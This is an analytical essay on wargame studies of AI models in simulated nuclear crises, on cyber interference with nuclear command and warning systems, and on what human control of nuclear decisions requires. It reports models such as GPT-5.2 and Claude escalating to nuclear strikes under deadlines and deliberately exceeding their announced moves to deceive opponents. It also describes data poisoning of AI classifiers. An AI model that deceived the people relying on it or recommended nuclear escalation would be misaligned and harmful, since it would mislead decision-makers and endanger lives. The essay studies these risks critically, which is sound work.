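In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had 1,944 warheads and the more accurate missiles, while the other had 347 warheads and a far larger army.

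On every turn, each model wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, but each could use the opponent's recent announcements and actions to judge whether to believe its next announcement.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number that the models did not see. Returning to pre-crisis positions is 0, all-out conventional war is 100, and the first hint of nuclear use is 125. A tactical nuclear strike, on a military target in the disputed area, is 450. Threatening the opponent's cities is 850, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. Eight kinds of concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, have numbers below 0.

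After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to how much further it had gone, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a side could use nuclear weapons and still win. In Claude's game against itself, one side was 3.95 points behind on turn 5, threatened the other's cities on turn 7, and won.

### What deadlines changed

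Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about, though half of these games ended in an outright win well before the deadline. Claude escalated to about the same level in both kinds of game, but GPT-5.2 behaved very differently. Without a deadline, its median peak was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it was 900. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold of 450 in one of its six plays without a deadline (17%) and in all eight with one. (A game against itself counts as two plays.)

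| Games won against other models | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

In one game, the side holding more territory on turn 15 would win all of a disputed mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind when that turn came. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

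These deadlines are set in turns rather than minutes, so they take away the option of waiting without reducing the time to think. GPT-5.2 could write as long an analysis on the last turn as on the first. The games therefore do not show how a shortage of thinking time affects decisions, which the simulations with human presidents were meant to test.

Losing that option can change a player's best move even if the player's preferences stay the same. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and a nuclear strike gives the losing side a 30% chance of winning. With ten turns left, that side might have a 40% chance of winning by other means, so it should hold back. On the last turn that chance is zero, so it should strike. But if the strike also has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, which the player values at −100, the strike is worth 0.3 − 5 = −4.7, and accepting defeat is better even on the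 last turn. The scoring rules don't include a penalty for nuclear war, so a model's aversion to it would have to come from training.

Payne suspects that training may have made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until the alternative was certain defeat, because developers reward models for answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The scoring rules alone would also explain much of the change.

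The comparison is also weak because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. In one deadline scenario, both leaders were told that the opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, they were told that defeat would mean the end of their government, and that "all options must be considered". A model might escalate in these scenarios even without a deadline. The race for minerals is better evidence, since its description mentions neither nuclear weapons nor national survival, and GPT-5.2 still peaked at 450 and 725 in its two games. Payne also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 faced the first-strike scenario with no enforced deadline and tended to de-escalate.

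The difference between one crossing in six plays and eight in eight is unlikely to be luck. If both kinds of game were equally likely to produce a crossing, a split this lopsided would arise about three times in a thousand. This calculation treats the plays as independent, which is not quite true, because two of the six were the two sides of one game. It also cannot separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

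### How often the models used nuclear weapons

The study's 95% figure is easy to misread because Payne uses it for two different measures. He first gives it as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals short of nuclear use, such as putting weapons on alert. Later he gives it as the share of games with at least some tactical nuclear use. Both could be true, since 20 of 21 games is 95%, but the second figure may be too high. It seems to count every game in which a side reached 450 or above, a range that includes the threats at 850 and 950. In its two games in the standoff scenario, for example, GPT-5.2 peaked at 850 and 950, and neither action involves firing a weapon.

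The rates for each model are more informative:

| Level reached, as a share of each model's 14 plays | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals (125 or above) | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threats against cities (850 or above) | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Even if some of the plays in the second row were only threats, the models were far more willing to cross the nuclear threshold than any government has been since 1945. All-out war was rare, and only Gemini deliberately chose it, on turn 4 of a game in the first-strike scenario.

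No model chose a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action they took was returning to the original positions, which they chose 45 times, or about 7% of the time. This is less surprising given that the side that escalates further gains territory under the rules, and that in several scenarios the models were told that backing down would lead to further losses, though Payne finds it alarming. A fairer test would include a crisis in which a small concession was clearly the best move.

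### Accidents that looked deliberate

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from a rule that Payne added to imitate accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 (a final warning) in one game and 725 (several tactical strikes) in the other, and the rule raised both to 1,000 (all-out war). Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but makes clear in the main text that it did not.

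The rule doesn't fully excuse GPT-5.2's choice of a final warning. A final warning is one step below all-out war, so any accident would mean all-out war. The choice therefore carried at least a 5% chance of that result, whether or not GPT-5.2's written reasoning took this into account. Schelling's climbers likewise risk an accidental fall when they move closer to the edge.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Only the side that had an accident was notified, and it was prompted to consider explaining. But no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, much as governments in Jervis's examples mistook what agents did on their own for policy.

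In these games, it was usually reasonable to guess that a surprising escalation was deliberate. Claude nearly always did what it announced when little was at stake, but went further than announced in 60% to 70% of its more serious moves. Suppose an opponent deliberately goes further than announced in 60% of its moves, and accidents cause the same thing in 10% of the rest, or 4% of the total. A surprising escalation is then deliberate in 60 cases out of 64, or about 94%. A player that often deceives its opponent will therefore have trouble persuading it that a real accident wasn't deliberate.

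### Asking the same question five times

Payne ran each matchup only once or twice per scenario, so the games are weak evidence of whether a model would do the same thing again. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested this directly. Their benchmark has 151 short scenarios by specialists in international relations, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country and adding sentences to the text. They asked each of eight models every question five times and collected about 380,000 responses.

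In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: do not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The options were shuffled each time. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu AI's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

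All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Many of the disagreements were minor, such as threatening conventional force in one run and using it in the next. But on 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The Chinese model DeepSeek did this on 42% of the questions.

A single trial can be badly misleading. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to a question. Someone who asks once has an 80% chance of missing that recommendation, and someone who asks five times still has a 33% chance of missing it. If two analysts each ask once, there is a 32% chance that one gets the recommendation and the other doesn't.

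Some of this variation arises because language models pick each word partly at random. The team used a standard setting that allows a fair amount of randomness. An operator could turn it down and get the same answer almost every time, but that would only hide how close the model had been to giving a different one. Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on the escalation questions and recommended nuclear use most often.

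The share of nuclear answers varied widely with the country the model was advising. Averaged over all eight models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and under 10% for the United States. For GLM, it was 55% for North Korea and 13% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies. In a sample of responses they examined, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

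Adding pressure to the wording had less effect. The team added two sentences, one saying the country's survival might be at stake and the other saying some officials wanted a strategic nuclear strike. Together, these raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. For the other five models, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

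### One model, very different results

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, as did a third. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game in which two countries compete for a resource. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons, whose leaders expect to win. The opponent cannot retaliate, and a nuclear launch guarantees victory. The instructions don't mention civilians or ethics.

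| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country in a single question | Under 0.01% of escalation answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead an invented country for up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 plays (450 or above) |
| Payne, deadline | Lead an invented country with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 plays (450 or above) |
| Touchent, in English | Advise on the last move of a board game | 100% of answers |

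The rows are not strictly comparable, since a long game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a single question offers only one. But the range is so wide that GPT-5.2 has no general rate of nuclear use that a buyer could look up. The result depends heavily on whether the rules reward winning and whether they penalize nuclear war.

Details that should not matter, such as language, can also change the result. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when the two sides were level and the instructions were in English, but in only 17% when the instructions were in Japanese. When Claude's side was already winning easily, it launched in 40% of English runs. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised this to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese lowered it to 37%. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

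### Good reasoning and unstable choices

The models often reasoned well about strategy. In the first-strike scenario, Claude pointed out that its intelligence about the coming attack was only moderately reliable, and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. It first returned its forces to their original positions, and later won.

The models' forecasts were also fairly accurate on average but sometimes failed when errors mattered most. On the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking, because it had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat. Claude predicted a nuclear test as a show of force. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won. In another game, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's record of backing down and predicted a conventional attack, just before the tactical strikes that an accident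 turned into all-out war. Both models assumed that an opponent with no time left would act as it had when it could still wait.

Threats also worked poorly, with opponents de-escalating on the next turn after only 27% of the 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". A selection problem that Fearon found in studies of real crises weakens this as evidence against deterrence. A model is more likely to make threats when its opponent is already likely to escalate. A better test would compare the 27% with how often opponents de-escalated in similar positions without being threatened.

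Whether the models were rational depends on what "rational" means. Escalating on the last turn can be instrumentally rational in a game that rewards winning and does not penalize nuclear war. But instrumental rationality also requires consistent preferences, and a model that recommends a nuclear threat in one run and restraint in the next, given the same facts, does not seem to have them. Choosing at random can be rational for a player who gains by being unpredictable, as in poker, but an adviser answering a single question has no such reason to do so.

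Looking for preferences may be a mistake. Jensen and colleagues describe only patterns in the models' outputs and avoid saying that models believe or want anything. GPT-5.2 described its tactical strikes as controlled and limited to military targets. This reads like moral concern, but a model's stated reasons may not show what determined its choice. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet launched in one of the 13 English runs in which its reasoning used moral language, and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. The moral language may have restrained it, or the same process may have produced both the language and the restraint.

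### Whether the simulations are valid

One objection is that the models were only playing a role. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so it is not surprising that models playing this leader wrote about using their unpredictability as a weapon. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role. That reply addresses the differences between models but not their general readiness to escalate, which could still come from the rules that every game shared. Touchent chose a board game partly because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about using nuclear weapons. Their moves in the game are therefore poor evidence of what they would advise if a user asked openly about a real strike. But military planners also run exercises and wargames, so a model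 that escalates only in games could still affect their plans.

Critics can also object that a model has nothing to lose in a nuclear war, real or simulated. Payne suggests that it lacks the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. This makes the games a poor guide to how human leaders behave. The objection is weaker when the games are used to study models, because a model advising a real government would have nothing to lose either.

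The models in these studies also go out of date quickly, as Payne acknowledges, and results with newer models are mixed. In Touchent's English game, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, but launched in 90% of runs when it was losing badly and had no other way to win. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports on a two-player strategy game whose players include GPT-5.5, a later model than those Payne tested. Of 36 matches under the game's more recent rules, 28 ended in a nuclear victory, four in military conquest and one in peace. Those rules make nuclear weapons one of the ways to win, so the count shows that the models found an effective strategy, not that they would recommend it to a government.

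Fixed lists of options are another problem, because a real adviser could suggest talks or ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues checked this by repeating a sample of questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all subjects, they proposed 40 alternatives. For 28 of them, at least one of two reviewers thought the alternative was closest to the option the model had usually picked before. Of the remaining 12 alternatives, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The fixed options therefore distort the results somewhat, but probably do not create the pattern.

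The usual reply to these objections is that language models already inform people who work on defence. Jensen and colleagues cite GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI tools, and a newspaper report that Claude was central to the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Neither shows that a model has advised anyone on using nuclear weapons, but they make it likely that models will help write some of the assessments that leaders read in a crisis. This is a good reason to test models, but it does not mean that a score from a board game predicts what a model would do in a real war room, where it would have different instructions, documents and tools.

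A person would also review the model's recommendations before any decision, and might reject a bad one or accept it because of automation bias. None of these studies measured which is more likely. Jensen and colleagues propose giving human experts the same scenarios and then studying people and models working together. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether a model that suggests nuclear threats in 15% of its answers would make a team of advisers more or less aggressive.

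## How hacking and deception undermine trust in automated systems

The language models in these tests gave unstable advice even though nobody was interfering with them. In a real crisis, an opponent might try to make a warning system or an AI adviser fail, or make people think it had failed.

### Four kinds of interference

An opponent can block communications so that a warning, a report or an order never arrives. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) considers cables on a country's own territory the most secure links, because an attacker has to reach them physically. Radio and satellite links are more exposed. The Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* argues that the military expects to attack enemy communications in a war, but its plans ignore the escalation that could follow.

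Spoofing leaves the link working but sends false signals through it. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describes how false information about the centrifuges' speed led the control system to run them too fast and wear them out.

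An opponent can also corrupt the data or the model behind an AI system. In data poisoning, an attacker adds misleading examples to a classifier's training data. The classifier may then handle most signals well but fail on the ones the attacker cares about. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies and strategic stability warns that this problem could spread from civilian AI to military systems. A poisoned classifier may be harder to notice than a dead radio because it keeps giving confident answers.

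Leaders also follow a crisis through the news and social media, where false stories can mislead them without anyone breaking into a computer. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to a fabricated report that Israel had threatened his country with nuclear weapons by writing on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious, and the matter ended there. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks online propaganda could be destabilising in a nuclear crisis if it confused leaders about what was happening or what the opponent intended.

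Cold War planners may have intended to combine several of these methods. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) describes an American programme named Canopy Wing, known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. The programme reportedly included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines, though the details remain sketchy.

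### What suspicion does to a warning

In the earlier example of a severe crisis, the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 a day. Over 100,000 such days, there were 99 true warnings and about 100 false alarms, so a warning meant about a 50% chance of attack. Now suppose officers believe there is also a 1% chance each day that someone will feed the sensor a fake attack. Over the same period, they would expect about 1,000 fake attacks as well, so a warning would mean only about an 8% chance of a real one.

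The officers' estimate falls to 8% whether or not an intruder exists. If they are wrong about the intruder, the true chance is still 50%, and they may dismiss a real attack.

A second sensor helps only if the officers trust it. If they are sure that nobody could fake its readings, a matching report raises their estimate of the chance of an attack from 8% to about 99%. If they think the same intruder would fake both sensors' readings, the report raises their estimate only to about 9%.

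A 1% daily chance of a faked attack is probably an overestimate for most crises. A state that faked its own attack would risk provoking real retaliation. A third country might try to start a war between two others, but Lindsay points out that anyone proposing this scenario would have to explain what that country expected to gain.

Distrust of a warning system can also prevent a war. A country that would launch at a 50% chance of attack should wait if distrust lowers its estimate to 8%, and if the warning is false, waiting keeps it from starting a war by mistake. Distrust is most dangerous when the attack is real and the country's missiles could not survive it.

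Fear that an attacker has blinded the sensor has the opposite effect, because it makes the absence of a warning less reassuring. If leaders have the same sensor and don't suspect interference, a day without a warning means the probability that an attack is under way is about 1 in 100,000. If they believe an attacker would have an even chance of blinding the sensor first, that probability is about fifty times higher, though still small, at about 1 in 2,000.

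Leaders would be more frightened if several sensors suddenly failed together. Stephen Cimbala, a political scientist whom Gartzke and Lindsay quote, feared that a government might then strike first instead of waiting to retaliate. Gartzke and Lindsay reply that it might equally conclude it was weaker than it had thought, and look for a compromise.

### Why hidden access is dangerous

Nuclear weapons deter partly because a government can show them to its opponents. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square, and knowing about them did little to help the United States stop them. But an opponent can usually block secret access to its computers once it learns of it. Gartzke and Lindsay note that Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

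A state that has broken into its opponent's nuclear command system has an advantage it cannot reveal without losing it. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. The two sides then judge the balance of power differently, and neither can correct the other.

Suppose states A and B are in a crisis. A would lose 200 by yielding and 1,000 if B retaliated with nuclear weapons. B believes its missiles have a 90% chance of working, so it thinks A would lose 900 on average in a war and expects A to yield. But A has secretly reduced that chance to 10%. A expects to lose only 100 in a war, so it stands firm. B also stands firm because it thinks A is bluffing.

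If B knew the truth, it might back down. But if A told B, B could repair its system, and A would again expect to lose 900. B is instrumentally rational throughout, but it acts on a false belief that A has good reason not to correct.

What matters in a crisis is both whether there is an intrusion and whether the target believes there is one. Gartzke and Lindsay consider each combination:

| What the target believes | If there is no intrusion | If there is a real intrusion |
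|---|---|---|
| Its system is sound | Deterrence works normally | War is more likely because the two sides judge the balance differently |
| Its opponent has access that it cannot remove | The opponent may bluff successfully, or the target may strike early | The opponent may win concessions, or the target may strike early |
| It has found and removed an intrusion | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

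A state whose missiles work may back down, or strike early, because it wrongly thinks an opponent has disabled them. Even if a state successfully repairs a breach, it now believes its opponent was preparing to disarm it. That belief may be mistaken. Lindsay explains that spies and saboteurs break into networks in much the same way, and the target often cannot tell which it has found.

A's calculation also depends on knowing that its access will work, but it can't fully test this without risking discovery. If the chance of retaliation is still 90%, A is about to choose a war in which it will lose 900 to avoid losing 200. A cautious government might keep the access in case war came and otherwise act as though it didn't exist. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that some access might survive discovery long enough to be useful as a threat, but they expect such opportunities to be brief.

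They consider the problem most serious between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state is more likely to gain access, and the weaker one has fewer weapons to disable and may not detect the intrusion. Hacking is more likely to fail between two states with good defences and large arsenals.

Lindsay later listed 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation, though he stresses that all are very unlikely. Most depend on confusion, panic or error. He considers the commitment problem the most dangerous because it could happen even to calm, careful leaders, but he doubts that many states could gain the access it requires. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposes a mathematical version of the problem based on the game of chicken, as a first step towards fuller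 models.

### What 580 players did

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame that tested how people would respond to such access. It had 580 players in 115 teams, at venues that included military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory. Most players were American, and about one in six had nuclear expertise.

Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally powerful neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a disputed region and taken control of the region. In the second, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 kinds of action. No opposing team responded to their plans.

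The organisers randomly divided the teams into four groups. One group learned that they could hack the neighbour's nuclear command system and stop it from launching. A second learned that the neighbour could do this to them. A third had both the access and the vulnerability, and a fourth had neither. The organisers described the access and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms, saying that an attack would probably work but that nobody knew for how long.

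Schneider and colleagues tested three hypotheses. The first was that vulnerable teams would fear losing control of their weapons and use them early. The second was that uncertainty would make teams more cautious. The third was that teams with access to the neighbour's system would become overconfident and more aggressive.

| Team's position | Nuclear alert in the first scenario | Nuclear use in the second scenario |
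|---|---|---|
| Access to the neighbour's system, no vulnerability | 41% | 21% |
| Both access and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with access to the neighbour's system used them in the second. If the groups were about the same size, the 21% and 11% represent roughly six and three teams. Chance is unlikely to explain why all nine had access, but it could easily explain the difference between six and three.

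Vulnerability seems to have made players more cautious. In the first scenario, about 60% of players whose teams were vulnerable and had no access of their own said the vulnerability restrained their use of nuclear weapons. In the second, 48% said so. Some doubted that their weapons would work. No team cited fear of being hacked in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

Players trusted their own hacking much more than its description justified. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with access but no vulnerability used their access, as did 92% of teams with both. A little over 30% of teams without access planned a cyberattack on the neighbour's nuclear command system anyway. Many players thought hacking was less likely than an air strike to cause escalation because it was covert.

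Most plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear weapons also involved hacking. Of the 43 teams that described a counterforce campaign in the second scenario, 20 relied on hacking alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, and four planned other attacks without it. Teams with a hack that might soon stop working had a reason to strike while it still worked.

Caution also led some of the vulnerable teams to make worrying plans. To make sure they could still retaliate, they planned to give lower-level commanders authority to use nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for either a nuclear attack or a successful hack of the command system. Under that order, a commander who mistook a computer fault for a hack could start a nuclear war. The evidence for these choices comes from the teams' written plans, which are a better guide to how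 some players reasoned than to how common such choices would be.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the hacking much more powerful than it would probably be in reality. This choice strengthens the finding that vulnerability did not lead teams to strike first, because a milder threat should create even less pressure. It weakens the findings about access, because the organisers gave players an unusually good weapon and no opponent who could retaliate. The two states were also equally strong, so the results are little help in judging the case that worries Gartzke and Lindsay most. The game also did not test faked warnings, because players learned that the neighbour could disable their forces, not deceive their sensors.

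### Networks that serve two purposes

In her 2026 article, Schneider argues that the danger depends on how a command network is built. Some networks send everything through a few large hubs, which are efficient and easy to control. Others spread the work across many small sites with several routes between them.

Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of disabling any one site. If all orders pass through a single hub, the attacker has a 60% chance of stopping them. If any of five independent sites could send the orders, the chance of disabling all five is about 8%. But if all five run software with the same flaw, the chance may be close to 60%.

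Networks also differ in whether they serve nuclear forces alone. When the same satellites, communications or command centres serve both nuclear and conventional forces, specialists call them entangled. Schneider expects each combination to create a different main risk:

| Network | Nuclear forces only | Nuclear and conventional forces |
|---|---|---|
| A few large hubs | Deliberate nuclear attack | Inadvertent escalation |
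| Many small sites | Safest from hacking, but costly and inefficient | Accidental nuclear use |

An attacker is most tempted to strike first when it is confident it can disable a whole command system at once, so large hubs increase the risk of deliberate attack. Entanglement between conventional and nuclear systems creates a risk of inadvertent escalation. Suppose a state disables a satellite station because it helps the enemy aim conventional missiles. If the station also relays nuclear warnings, the enemy may think a nuclear attack is about to begin. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) examines this risk in a conventional war. Acton has also described how malware might spread by accident from a conventional military system to a nuclear one, and how a state might blame its opponent for a third country's hacking.

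Separating the networks would make such mistakes less likely but would also make nuclear systems easier to identify as targets. Shared systems also have practical advantages. Schneider writes that having many sensors, a large share of them used for both purposes, makes it much harder to blind a country by disabling a few. But their data flow into a few processing centres, which become more valuable targets. States also keep nuclear command centres few so that a rogue officer or official cannot order a launch.

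Schneider considers attacks on trust in data the most likely and most dangerous kind. An intruder who altered a few readings might lead officers to doubt everything on their screens, especially if they didn't understand how the software combined the data. She fears that crews on high alert, with authority to launch, could then use nuclear weapons by accident.

Her own wargame gives some reason to doubt this, since players who distrusted their systems mostly held back. She also acknowledges that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms. But the players had about three hours for two scenarios and never had to judge a missile warning within minutes. The danger she describes depends on distrust combining with high alert and predelegation, so a government can reduce it by avoiding those policies, even if it can't keep every intruder out.

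### Whether confidence can be earned

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks nuclear systems have been safe partly because their designers avoided software in the most critical functions. Three principles help prevent a bomb from exploding by accident. Isolation keeps stray electrical energy away from the parts that set off the weapon. Incompatibility means only a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce can arm it. Inoperability means essential parts fail in a fire or crash before the safety barriers do. Engineers can build much of this from simple mechanical parts and examine nearly every way those parts could behave.

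Engineers cannot test every combination of inputs for most software. A program with 50 inputs, each either on or off, has more than a thousand trillion combinations, and checking them all at a million tests a second would take about 36 years. Engineers can test a random sample instead. If about 3,000 realistic tests produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that the program fails less than once in 1,000 uses. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure.

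Those figures apply only if real use resembles the tests, which is unlikely when someone is trying to make the system fail. If a program fails on only one input in a billion, ordinary use will rarely reveal the flaw, but an opponent who finds that input can use it every time.

Testing each part separately can also miss problems in how the parts work together. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software mistook a normal signal from its unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines too soon. Leveson notes that the legs and the software both met their specifications. She also describes a safety analysis of an American missile-defence system, presenting a fictional version of the system to protect the details. In one scenario, the messages enabling and cancelling a launch travelled by different channels, so a delay could make them arrive in the wrong order.

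Leveson concludes that engineers should keep nuclear command systems as simple as possible and avoid AI, because nobody can currently provide enough assurance that it is safe. She concedes that these systems will no longer be able to avoid software in critical functions. Her own counterexample is the Space Shuttle's flight software, which was complex for its time but had very few errors in flight. NASA achieved this with detailed requirements, strict reviews and close control over every change. Unlike a neural network, however, that software followed written rules that engineers could inspect.

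Her argument is strongest for software that could release a weapon or authorise its use. It is weaker for a program that only flags a possible sensor fault, because officers can check the sensor themselves, though automation bias could stop them from checking. Simple hardware can fail too, as the chip did in June 1980.

An air gap, which physically separates a system from outside networks, is one of the few security measures Leveson considers highly successful. It can still be breached through the equipment and updates people bring in. Stuxnet is widely believed to have reached a plant that was not connected to the internet. An air gap also does little against spoofing, because a warning sensor has to receive signals from the outside world.

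Leveson therefore recommends designing systems so that an intruder who gets in cannot do serious harm. In a warning centre, for example, officers could keep a separate way to contact each radar station, so that they would have other evidence if the main display showed false data.

### What AI adds to hacking

AI could make it cheaper to find software flaws and write programs that exploit them. AI companies and government institutes test models' hacking ability by having them attack simulated networks. Success shows that a model can exploit the kinds of flaws in those networks, but it is not evidence that anyone can use AI to get into a nuclear command system. These systems may have no outside connection, run on unusual equipment and have staff looking for intruders.

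Lindsay's account of the obstacles suggests where AI might help an attacker, who would need detailed intelligence about the system, technical expertise, rehearsals, an understanding of how the staff would react, and a way to monitor the operation. If an operation had five stages, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be about 0.2%. If AI raised the chance to 90% for the two stages that mainly involve software, the total would be nine times as high, at about 2%, but the operation would still nearly always fail.

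Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. The roundtable's *Introduction* suggests that better cybersecurity could help leaders communicate reliably with their forces in a crisis. It also reports that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its operations against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026. Neither case shows that anyone has broken into a working nuclear command system.

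AI could still damage trust in a warning system without giving anyone access to it. Suppose officers put the daily chance of a faked warning at 0.1%. In the crisis described earlier, a warning would then mean about a 33% chance of attack. If reports of more capable AI hackers led officers to raise their estimate to 1%, the same warning would mean only an 8% chance of attack, even if nobody had tampered with the sensor.

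## What human control of a nuclear decision would have to mean

When officers cannot tell whether a display shows a real attack, a fake one or a software error, someone still has to decide what to do. Most nuclear-armed states have promised that a human will make that decision, but a government can keep this promise and still leave that person very little to decide.

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains the usual terms. A person is "in the loop" if a weapon system cannot attack until that person has selected the target and authorised the attack. A person "on the loop" can stop a system that otherwise acts by itself. These terms specify who has to act, but not whether that person is in a position to judge. In a fuller sense, a leader controls a nuclear decision only with all of the following:

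1. Authority to refuse. The leader can say no, and nothing launches if the leader says no or does nothing.
2. Independent information. At least some of the evidence does not come from the machine that made the recommendation.
3. Understanding. The leader knows what the recommendation rests on, how it could be wrong and what each option would do.
4. Time. The leader can finish a check that might change the decision.

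### A leader with three minutes

Suppose an AI system merges the satellite and radar data and reports that an attack is 95% likely. The president has three minutes to respond, which is near the top of Lewis's estimate of the time available for a launch before the silos are hit. An officer reads out three options, each a nuclear strike of a different size.

The president has the authority to refuse every option, but refusing isn't listed as one. In Weiner's survey experiment, some people chose a strike only when the list of options left out "don't launch".

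There is no information independent of the software. Several advisers may agree that the attack is real, but if they are all relying on the same 95% estimate, their agreement adds no evidence. The response options may also be based on the software's assessment. If the software has misjudged what the missiles are aimed at, those options will be designed for the wrong attack.

The president needs to know whether the radars have confirmed the missiles, whether the software has encountered this kind of rocket before, and what the country would lose by waiting. The briefing includes none of this. The president does not need to know how a neural network works. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may not realise that AI has shaped their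 picture of events, and may have no time in a crisis to ask.

If the president has three minutes, hearing the assessment might take one and hearing the options another, leaving one. If it takes two minutes to reach a radar station, the president cannot complete the check that might expose a mistake. Thirty more seconds would not change that, but two more minutes might allow the check. Even ten more minutes would help little if everyone the president could call had only the same display.

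The president picks the option and authorises it, so a human is in the loop here. But three of the four requirements are not met, and the authority to refuse is weaker than it looks. Those three could also go unmet without AI, if a single officer had written the assessment. AI makes the problem worse where it replaces several analysts whose disagreement might otherwise have reached the president.

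### What states have promised

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that when he suggested in 2021 that the United States rule out using AI for nuclear decisions, Pentagon officials found the idea odd. In August 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ...". Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI.

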